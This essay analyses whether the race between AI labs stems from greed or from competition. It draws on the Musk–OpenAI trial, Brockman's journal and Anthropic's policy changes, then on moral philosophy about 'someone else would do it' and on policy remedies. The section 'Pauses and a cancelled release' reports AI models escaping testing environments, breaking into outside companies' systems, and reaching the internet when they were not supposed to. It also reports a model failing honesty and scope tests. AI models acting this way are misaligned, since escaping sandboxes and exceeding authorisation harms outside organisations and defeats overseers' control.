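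Much of the founders' fear was about Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, belonged to Google. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Musk was obsessed with the idea that Hassabis and his corporate bosses would dominate the world's most powerful technology, while Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* finds the same fear throughout the trial documents and quotes a warning that a good future was very unlikely unless someone could "slow Demis down". If Axios is right about Hassabis, the founders may have entered the race partly because they misjudged a rival, as suspicious players do in a stag hunt. But even if they had trusted him, they could reasonably have worried about Google, which owned DeepMind.

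OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its backers pledged $1 billion to develop AI free of commercial pressure (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026). The size of the pledge was itself a response to competitors. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk said in an email quoted by Fortune (2024) that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, roughly a seventh of the pledge.

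OpenAI's founding is therefore close to the case where a developer has a strong rival and little to gain. It fits competition better than a desire for money, because nobody can own shares in a non-profit. According to emails that OpenAI has published, Altman also planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But people can also be greedy for power or status, and the first person to build a machine as capable as a human would have plenty of both.

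### Brockman's journal

In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and began to discuss a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk agreed to the change but demanded full control. It reports him saying that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk told the jury that his co-founders had refused him a fair share, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Both accounts come from people who now run competing companies.

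Brockman's private journal is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time and presumably did not expect a court to read it. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune (2026) calls the notes the most damaging evidence for Musk's claim that OpenAI had deceived him. OpenAI's post quotes the journal at length but omits the question about $1B.

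This is the clearest sign of a wish for great wealth in OpenAI's early records. It would amount to greed only if a billion dollars would not have been enough. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's charitable foundation. The question is close to a test of whether any amount would satisfy him, but not a conclusive one, because someone might keep shares to retain influence over the company or to give them away later.

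In an entry from November 2017, Brockman gave money less weight than independence. Musk had proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and might have started a competitor there if Brockman and his colleagues refused. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred a "b-corp", a company with a declared public purpose, but would rather stay a non-profit than join Tesla. If they had wanted only to get rich, shares in Tesla should have been tempting. He also estimated that they needed at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". So they did not need to take investors' money immediately to avoid falling behind, although they expected to need about $10 billion eventually.

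In the same entry, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that his notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. OpenAI replies that he was explaining why it would be wrong to accept Musk's terms, and that they never accepted them. Brockman also wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Both remarks show that he had a conscience, though he may still have acted against it.

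But the quarrel was about who would own and control the technology, and the published extracts contain almost nothing about how carefully anyone would test it. Even if Brockman badly wanted a billion dollars, that would not show that OpenAI later skipped a safety test for that reason. One would need similarly frank notes about decisions to release models to show that.

### OpenAI becomes a business

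In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, created a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time.

Altman testified in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). If the best models cost billions to train and donors give only millions, even someone who cares little about money needs investors to build them. This may explain why Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, who disagree about a great deal, all ended up running companies that sell access to chatbots. But Altman's argument holds only if OpenAI had to build the best models. It could have remained a small charity that studied the safety of models built by others.

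The period from 2019 to 2022 comes closest to a case where a developer had much to gain and its rivals were behind, at least for publicly available language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, then sold access to GPT-3 and kept its inner workings secret. This behaviour is hard to interpret, because holding a model back may be a precaution but also lets a company charge for access.

In October 2022, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a start-up known for giving its image generator away. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The timing depended on a rival, which fits the competition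 explanation. But a monopolist would also want to keep newcomers from getting funded, and so would someone who believed that a race with fewer developers would be safer.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's own employees, he had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left. If a different chief executive had stayed, outsiders could have seen whether OpenAI became more cautious. Instead, the episode mainly showed how hard it was to replace a chief executive whom investors and staff wanted to keep. Murray and Andhov conclude that "commercial interests prevailed".

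OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. Microsoft holds 27 percent, and other investors and employees hold the rest. OpenAI says the foundation controls the company and holds a stake worth about $130 billion. Murray and Andhov describe the result as a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder.

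### The trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and betraying the charity he had helped fund. After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it. Musk promised to appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

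The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not settle whether its leaders were greedy. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk, who runs xAI, was asking the jury to distrust a profit motive that he shared. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control such a powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him. That is a respectable reason to refuse Musk control, but it was also convenient for Altman, who had wanted to be chief executive himself.

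Twelve former OpenAI employees gave more credible support to Musk's accusation when they filed a brief in the case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

### Why Anthropic joined the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has long described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Altman wrote something similar about Google in 2015. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Musk has also said that if somebody is going to build such an AI, he might as well try to be first. All of them may have been sincere, but at most one of their companies can be the most careful.

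The argument can also fail when the newcomer is more careful. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 percent if one of the existing companies wins the race and 10 percent if the newcomer wins, and the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of winning. By joining, it lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17 percent. But if its arrival makes everybody hurry, and this adds 5 points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 22 percent. In general, joining helps only if the added risk is smaller than the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by its advantage in safety, which here is 3 points. A founder who wants to join can easily be too optimistic about any of these numbers without lying.

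We learn little about a founder's motives from hearing him give this argument. Suppose we think he is equally likely to want mainly to prevent a disaster or mainly to get rich, and that 90 percent of founders with the first motive would give the argument, compared with 80 percent of those with the second. Hearing it should then raise our estimate that he mainly wants to prevent a disaster from 50 to only 53 percent. An act that a greedy person would rarely choose is much stronger evidence.

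Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article about how Anthropic interviews job candidates, reports that the company lost government contracts after refusing to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology. Greed could explain this only if Anthropic expected the refusal to win more business than it lost. Amodei has also repeatedly promised to give away 80 percent of his wealth. Doing so would probably still leave him very rich and would not limit his power over the company, but it would be hard to reconcile with an insatiable desire for money.

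In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable. The company had committed to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are, as the competition explanation predicts. It would also make sense for a company that cared only about preventing a disaster, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down alone removes the danger only while it is ahead. However, the change also protects Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic itself decides whether a lead is significant, so the condition could serve as an excuse never to pause.

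### Pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, said later that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

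OpenAI stopped again in late September, this time pausing the training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted days later, on 1 October, without any live internet access. OpenAI had also set other AI agents to look for security holes in the services connected to its training systems, and they had found some in almost every service.

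Around the same time, OpenAI canceled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

Both simple explanations predict that a developer with close rivals and a lot of money to gain will keep going, yet OpenAI and Anthropic stopped. Their leaders may have acted from conscience. But self-interest can also be a reason for caution, because a company whose models break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Businesses that let an AI agent work on their own files want that quality, so a company that cared only about profit might have held the model back too. The pauses are harder to explain as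 product improvement, because the breach in July hurt an outsider. But they came only after the incidents, when OpenAI already needed to repair its reputation.

The restraint caused only a short delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public for the first time. OpenAI said that the new model beat Anthropic's best model on one test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If OpenAI chose the date to spoil Anthropic's debut, then competition influenced the timing, but the model might simply have been ready then.

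*OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026), an article on a Russian-language technology site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI rates as "high" in its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that the company has added monitoring and stricter filters. If so, OpenAI held back one model for safety reasons and within two months was selling another that it considered more dangerous, in at least this respect, than any it had released before.

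### What insiders say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a longer period at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he was probably not speaking for money, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' interview with him (*Scoop*, 2026).

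In posts quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is a charge of thoughtlessness rather than greed. People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to do it themselves. He also made a moral criticism of Anthropic, calling its decision to enter the race "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should take, which is closer to a charge of arrogance than of greed.

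His evidence for the structural explanation is weaker than the headlines suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he calls Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. So he was mostly predicting what competition would do, based on a short time inside the company.

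He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This fits neither explanation neatly. People can sincerely fear a rival and still overestimate the threat, because the fear lets them keep doing very well-paid work they enjoy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Some who stay give less high-minded reasons. Ethics Unwrapped quotes a senior employee of an AI start-up who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked why he helped to build it, he said that in the meantime "I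 get to have a nice house and car". If he meant it, he was extraordinarily selfish. Andrew Marantz, a journalist writing about people like him, suggested greed as one possible motive, along with denial and ambition.

Insiders also point to the money companies have already raised. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion over five years, and argues that the leading developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn it back. An executive who stopped wanting money tomorrow would still have to satisfy investors, though he or his predecessors chose how much to raise from them.

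Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that AI companies still invite him to speak to their staff. He said employees continually ask one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" One would not expect such doubts from people driven by greed alone. But Kokotajlo believes that the researchers who make models more powerful are doing something wrong, and feeling conflicted does not stop them.

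### Are they afraid of AI or of each other?

The writer Cory Doctorow distrusts the fear itself. In Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. AI companies lose money on every new customer, and more with each generation of models.
2. Even if they fixed that, customers could switch to a better or cheaper chatbot at almost no cost, as many of OpenAI's did after a major update to Anthropic's Claude.
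3. So each company must keep spending to stay ahead, and none can settle down to collect its profits.
4. They could escape by agreeing not to compete, but such an agreement would be illegal, and Chinese developers about four months behind them would take their customers.
5. Talk of dangerous superintelligence might persuade the government to permit the agreement and protect them from China.

The industry strongly disputes the first step, but the others do not depend on it. The second and third give a good structural explanation of the race. When customers can easily switch, a small lead wins a large share of them, and in Polborn's model this pushes even players with a modest wish to win towards danger. The last step is a moral accusation that executives issue their warnings to protect their profits. Doctorow therefore attributes the spending to competition and the warnings to self-interest.

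Coxon reports that many executives soften their language about AI for the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear privately. If the fear were only a sales pitch, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is also difficult for Doctorow to explain. OpenAI had no product, customers or profit to protect when Altman asked his friend whether anyone could stop AI.

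This evidence suggests that at least some of the fear is real, but Doctorow could still be right that it is useful. An executive may not know whether he is calling for a slowdown out of fear or for profit. It is more useful to ask whether he would support a slowdown that made his own company lose its lead, a choice neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to make.

Anthropic's new policy could eventually show whether the company is driven by greed or by a sincere fear of worse developers. If outsiders agree that it has a significant lead while its safeguards are still inadequate, competition will no longer be a good reason to hurry, but the company will have more to gain than ever. Pausing at that point would be strong evidence that its fear was sincere, while the case for greed would be much stronger if it continued at full speed.

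## Does a structural explanation excuse the people involved?

Even if competition explained every risk that AI companies have taken, their leaders could still be to blame. An explanation of why something happened excuses a person only if it is also a reason not to blame them, and many explanations are not. Being late for work may explain why a driver was speeding, but he still deserves the fine. He would be excused if he was speeding because a stranger had cut his brakes.

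*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) gives the usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible for a harm: the person's act or omission must be one of its causes, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. A structural explanation shows that most people in the same position would have done much the same, which doesn't establish ignorance or compulsion. If nine officials in ten would take a certain bribe, the nine who take it still know what they are doing and could refuse. We might blame them less because the temptation was strong, but it doesn't excuse them entirely.

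Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does, but we have to judge him by the alternatives he had. Similarly, an AI company that can't realistically stop may still be able to spend another month testing.

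Understanding the structural pressures can even make a leader more blameworthy. Thompson argues that an executive can be blamed for his staff's mistake if he should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because the staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if he didn't foresee the exact mistake. An executive who tells journalists that the AI race pushes everyone to cut corners can hardly claim that he didn't expect his own engineers to do so.

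### George and the weapons laboratory

AI executives also have a more ambitious defence, which is that someone worse would build the technology if they did not. People who make excuses usually admit that they did something wrong, but executives who use this defence argue that building the technology was not wrong, because refusing would have led to something at least as bad.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of the text, he imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man points out that the laboratory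 will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more keenly.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good and harm that result, conclude that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will advance more slowly. Williams says that unless some further special factor applies, they must also think this is obviously the right answer. He doubts it could be right at all. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea, closely connected with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than for what other people do. By that idea, if George refuses and his rival makes a terrible weapon, the weapon is the rival's doing.

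The plea that George's adviser offers him can be set out as an argument:

1. If I don't do this, someone else will.
2. My replacement would do at least as much harm.
3. Only the difference I make matters morally.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

### Would someone else really do it?

An AI company that leaves the industry is rarely certain to be replaced. Suppose we expect a company's work to cause 1,000 deaths, and there is a probability of 0.8 that an equally dangerous competitor would take its place if it left. We would then expect 800 deaths if it left, so staying adds 200, even though someone else would probably do the work. If the company's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this causes another 100 deaths, staying adds 300.

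A replacement could be dangerous enough to reverse this result. With these numbers, the company does less harm by staying only if its replacement would cause more than 1,375 deaths, since 80 percent of 1,375 is the 1,100 deaths we expect if the company stays.

The assumption that rivals will fill any gap may be wrong. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one slowed down, the other two slowed down a little too.

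A company might accept all this but answer that its own chance of preventing a disaster is too small to matter. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that tiny chances matter when the stakes are very high or when people take the same chance very often. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each of the many components in many reactors has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will soon be a catastrophe. Likewise, if leaving the industry had a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people, leaving would save 1,000 lives on average.

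The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", considers a scientist in much the same position as George. Glover says accepting the weapons job may have worse results overall than refusing it, even if someone else is sure to take it. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, but if he accepts, the rival who loses the job probably won't choose his next project for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he may find it hard to keep the habit of deceit out of the rest of his life.

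Glover also describes what he calls spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, others lose confidence in it, so still fewer people buy it. In the same way, one scientist's refusal might make the next refusal easier.

Williams did not think effects like these would change the result for George, who is not prominent enough to set an example. That seems right, but the head of a leading AI company is about as prominent as anyone in the industry. Glover makes a similar exception for Bertrand Russell, whose refusal people would have noticed. But Glover admits that the side effects do not always count against taking the job. A scientist with no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work might have good reason to accept it.

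Letting people use the plea whenever they think it applies is also dangerous. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, warns that people would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour by claiming that it made no difference. Glover replies that a moral view can require its followers to keep parts of it secret without being inconsistent. This reply is not much use to AI companies, which make the plea in public and can hear their competitors making it too.

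### Is the difference one makes all that counts?

Parfit gives a good reason to judge an act by the difference it makes rather than by the person's share of what a group achieves. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people are ready to stand on a platform that will raise the lift and save them. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If she counted her share of the rescue, she would think that joining would save twenty lives, since five people would be saving a hundred. But the four can save the miners without her, so if she joined them, she would save no one and the ten others would die.

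The same reasoning seems to fail when two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference, and the plea would clear them both. Parfit calls this absurd and argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Thompson similarly objects that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, leaving nobody responsible.

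AI companies are more like the gunmen than like George. If George takes the laboratory job, his rival makes no weapons there, so there is no set of harmful acts for George to join. But several AI companies are building powerful models at the same time. If any one company's work would have been enough to cause a disaster, each could truthfully say that its own work made no difference, but by Parfit's principle they would all still have acted wrongly.

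Parfit applies this principle only to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which leaves out bystanders. It also excludes some people who make things better. In another of his cases, someone has poisoned a man, who is about to die in pain. A rescuer saves a third person's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man painlessly. Parfit thinks only the poisoner has done wrong. An AI company could claim to be like the rescuer, but it would have to show that the disaster was already coming and that its own work did not help cause it.

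Parfit later changed his mind. In his unfinished paper *What We Together Do* (1988), he says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together, and that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given the evidence. He notes that it would be hard to be sure that either bullet alone would have killed the man. If a gunman thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other bullet will kill, he should expect his own accurate shot to cause a tenth of a death. The calculation that left the AI company with a fifth of its harm uses the same kind of reasoning.

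Expected results may not settle every case. Where harm begins only once enough people have acted, a consequentialist can say that each act has some chance of triggering it. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, call this threshold argument the most promising reply for their opponents, but doubt that it succeeds. If a gunman were certain that the other bullet would kill the victim anyway, his own shot would make no expected difference. Most people would still call him a murderer, which is a reason to keep either Parfit's earlier principle or Williams's idea that we are specially responsible for our own acts.

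Glover distrusts that idea. He discusses a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world but not through me, and objects that other people may suffer when we refuse to take part in wrongdoing. If George refuses and his rival develops a deadlier gas, its victims will suffer as a result.

Glover thinks many of us are drawn to the principle because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire George's revulsion at chemical weapons and still think it led him to the wrong decision. Suppose instead that George is rich, has no objection to chemical weapons, and takes the job for a bonus. If he is lazier than his rival, the research will advance more slowly, so a utilitarian might approve of his decision without thinking well of him. An AI executive could similarly be right that someone worse would replace him, and still be greedy.

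### Many hands

Responsibility is also hard to assign inside a company. One team trains a model, another tests it, a manager sets the release date, the board approves it, and investors complain about delays. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a large organisation's actions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a responsibility void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, so there are still people to blame. For example, if a model causes harm because the testers missed a fault and their manager gave them only a week, the testers may be responsible for the oversight and the manager for the hurry.

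Glover argues that we should count even a tiny contribution to a harm as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. In his example, a hundred armed bandits steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each taking one bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. By this reasoning, an engineer who did a thousandth of the work on a harmful model has a small share of responsibility, at least if the harm grew with the amount of work.

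Thompson wants to hold individuals responsible more often than people usually do, but he accepts that their combined faults may be much smaller than the damage. He therefore adds a responsibility for design. If a structure predictably leads to harm, those who have the knowledge and power to change it, but don't, may be responsible for that harm. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individual officials. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands this political reason, but thinks an analysis that ignores individuals is a poor guide for future decision makers. A purely structural account of an AI disaster could be a poor guide for the same reason.

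### A duty without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits was often the wrong way to deal with a bad structure. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) proposes a "social connection model", in which people have obligations of justice because they take part in social processes that produce injustice. She applied it to problems such as the exploitation of workers in global supply chains. In her book *Responsibility for Justice*, Young argues that people can be implicated in an injustice, and so have these obligations, without being to blame for it.

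Young contrasts this with the more familiar liability model, which a court uses when it decides who caused an accident. Her model differs in five ways:

- It does not single out perpetrators from everyone else who contributed.
- It judges the background conditions that people normally take for granted.
- It looks mainly to the future.
- The people involved share the responsibility.
- They can carry it out only by acting together.

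On this view, an AI researcher working in a dangerous race would have a duty to help change it, even if she joined for good reasons and has never skipped a test. She would need to do more than be careful in her own work, for example by joining colleagues in asking for rules that would bind every company.

This answers the excuse of replaceability differently from Parfit's arithmetic. Even if someone else would take the researcher's place, she is part of the race now, so she shares the duty to change it. But on this view, many people with little power share that duty too, and the view does not specify how much each of them must do.

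A more serious objection is that Young's model may let guilty people off too easily. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that the model plays down the American people's culpability for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. An AI executive might similarly invoke everyone's shared duty to improve the future to avoid discussing his own past actions. But a shared duty does not cancel individual blame. If a chief executive hides a failed safety test, he is to blame for hiding it, and he also shares the industry's duty to make tests harder to hide.

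### Do companies make their own weather?

Unlike Aristotle's captain, who did not cause the storm, a large AI company that says competition left it no choice may have helped create that competition, in at least three ways. It can lobby against a safety rule, then say that it cannot be careful while its rivals are free to be careless. It can announce an early release date, which may lead its rivals to stop expecting it to finish its tests. In a stag hunt, this can be enough to make them cut their own tests. And it can offer salaries so high that researchers leave the universities and public agencies that might have checked its claims, while its own need for quick revenue grows.

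A company that has done these things helped create the structure, so it can't treat that structure as something that simply happened to it. Thompson's responsibility for design then applies especially strongly, because the company knows how the pressure arose and has some power to reduce it. A small start-up that joined the industry last year has a much better claim that the pressure existed before it arrived.

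Even a very large company can reply that its influence is limited. It does not control foreign governments, its competitors or the investors who compare it with those competitors. If it stopped developing AI, it might also lose the influence it has, because legislators and rival executives may stop listening to it.

This reply is reasonable, but it also depends on numbers. In the earlier example, staying in the industry caused 300 expected deaths. Suppose a safety law would save 2,000 lives, and the company's staying would raise the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Its influence would then save 200 expected lives, which is not enough to justify staying. If the increase were 20 points, it would save 400, which is enough. But a company can count these lives only if it uses its influence to support the law. If it lobbies against the law, its influence strengthens the case for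 leaving.

Staying in order to keep one's influence can also weaken that influence. Glover points out that a scientist who works on chemical weapons while campaigning against such work will look like a hypocrite to most people, however subtle his reasons. An AI company that asks for a slowdown while hurrying to release its next model faces the same suspicion of hypocrisy, though legislators may take its warnings more seriously because it knows the technology firsthand.

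## What would each diagnosis have us change?

Legislators who believe an AI company's warnings still have to decide how to respond. If greed is the main problem, they could try to get better people into the top jobs or reduce what those people stand to gain. If the main problem is the situation companies face, they could change the rules, the prize for winning or the number of competitors. Each remedy has a counterpart in the models of an AI race.

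| Remedy | Aimed at | What it changes in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leaders | Motive | How much a company wants to win, or minds a rival winning |
| Protection for dissenting staff | Motive | How soon others learn that a company has cut corners |
| Non-profit control, limits on returns | Motive | The prize for one company |
| Common safety rules | Situation | Every company's speed or safety effort |
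| Liability | Situation | How much of the harm a company counts |
| Sharing the winner's gains | Situation | How much better it is to win than to lose |
| Fewer competitors | Situation | The number of teams |
| Verification | Situation | Trust, and the delay before rivals can respond |

### Choosing better people

A board can appoint a cautious chief executive without waiting for anyone else. But in Polborn's model the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everybody, so a careful appointment makes the industry safer only if it replaces that competitor's leader. If three companies each have a 20 percent chance of appointing someone reckless, vetting that halved each company's chance would lower the chance of at least one reckless leader only from 49 to 27 percent. Nobody has shown that boards can vet people this well. The Dispositional Greed Scale asks people about their own greed, so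 anyone applying to run an AI company could guess which answers would make them look less greedy.

One careful company can still do some good. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows right down, it achieves 27 percent of the benefit of a rule that binds all three. Slowing only slightly could backfire, depending on the size of the prize. Rivals slow down too if the prize is more than three times what each would keep if it lost, but they speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

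Amodei has described another way for good conduct to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This can work on any rival that is short of talent, whether or not it is virtuous. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit. He also thinks Anthropic's example draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to behave well.

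Careful employees below the leadership also matter, if they can speak up. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Suppose 20 engineers know that their company skipped a test, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If legal protection doubled each engineer's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 88 percent. But a company that protects its critics while its rivals silence theirs exposes only its own faults and may look like the most dangerous one, so the protection works better as a law.

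Employees at different companies can also reassure each other. In 2026 American officials were pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in response. In TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers accuse the officials of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", a tactic they say works only while nobody knows where the others stand. If the companies are in a stag hunt, a letter like this makes each side more confident that the other will cooperate.

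Limiting returns reduces what investors can gain from taking risks. OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, which gave them little reason for caution until the company was enormously successful. A lower cap would have mattered sooner, but investors could then have chosen a rival without one. Non-profit control has a similar weakness, since the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman could not make the investors and staff accept its decision.

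### Rules and lawsuits

If a law slows every company equally, none of them falls behind the others by obeying. This is why the common rule in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe so much, from 75 to 6 percent. But it does so by delaying the most advanced AI by more than four years, which few legislators would accept. If they allowed a delay of at most one year, the best rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

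A rule about safety research alone would achieve less. In Gan's model, if every laboratory had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5 percent, laboratories would respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent.

Courts can make a company take into account harm it would otherwise ignore, even if its rivals don't cooperate. But courts need to know whom to hold liable, and Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that this was still uncertain when an autonomous system injures a member of the public.

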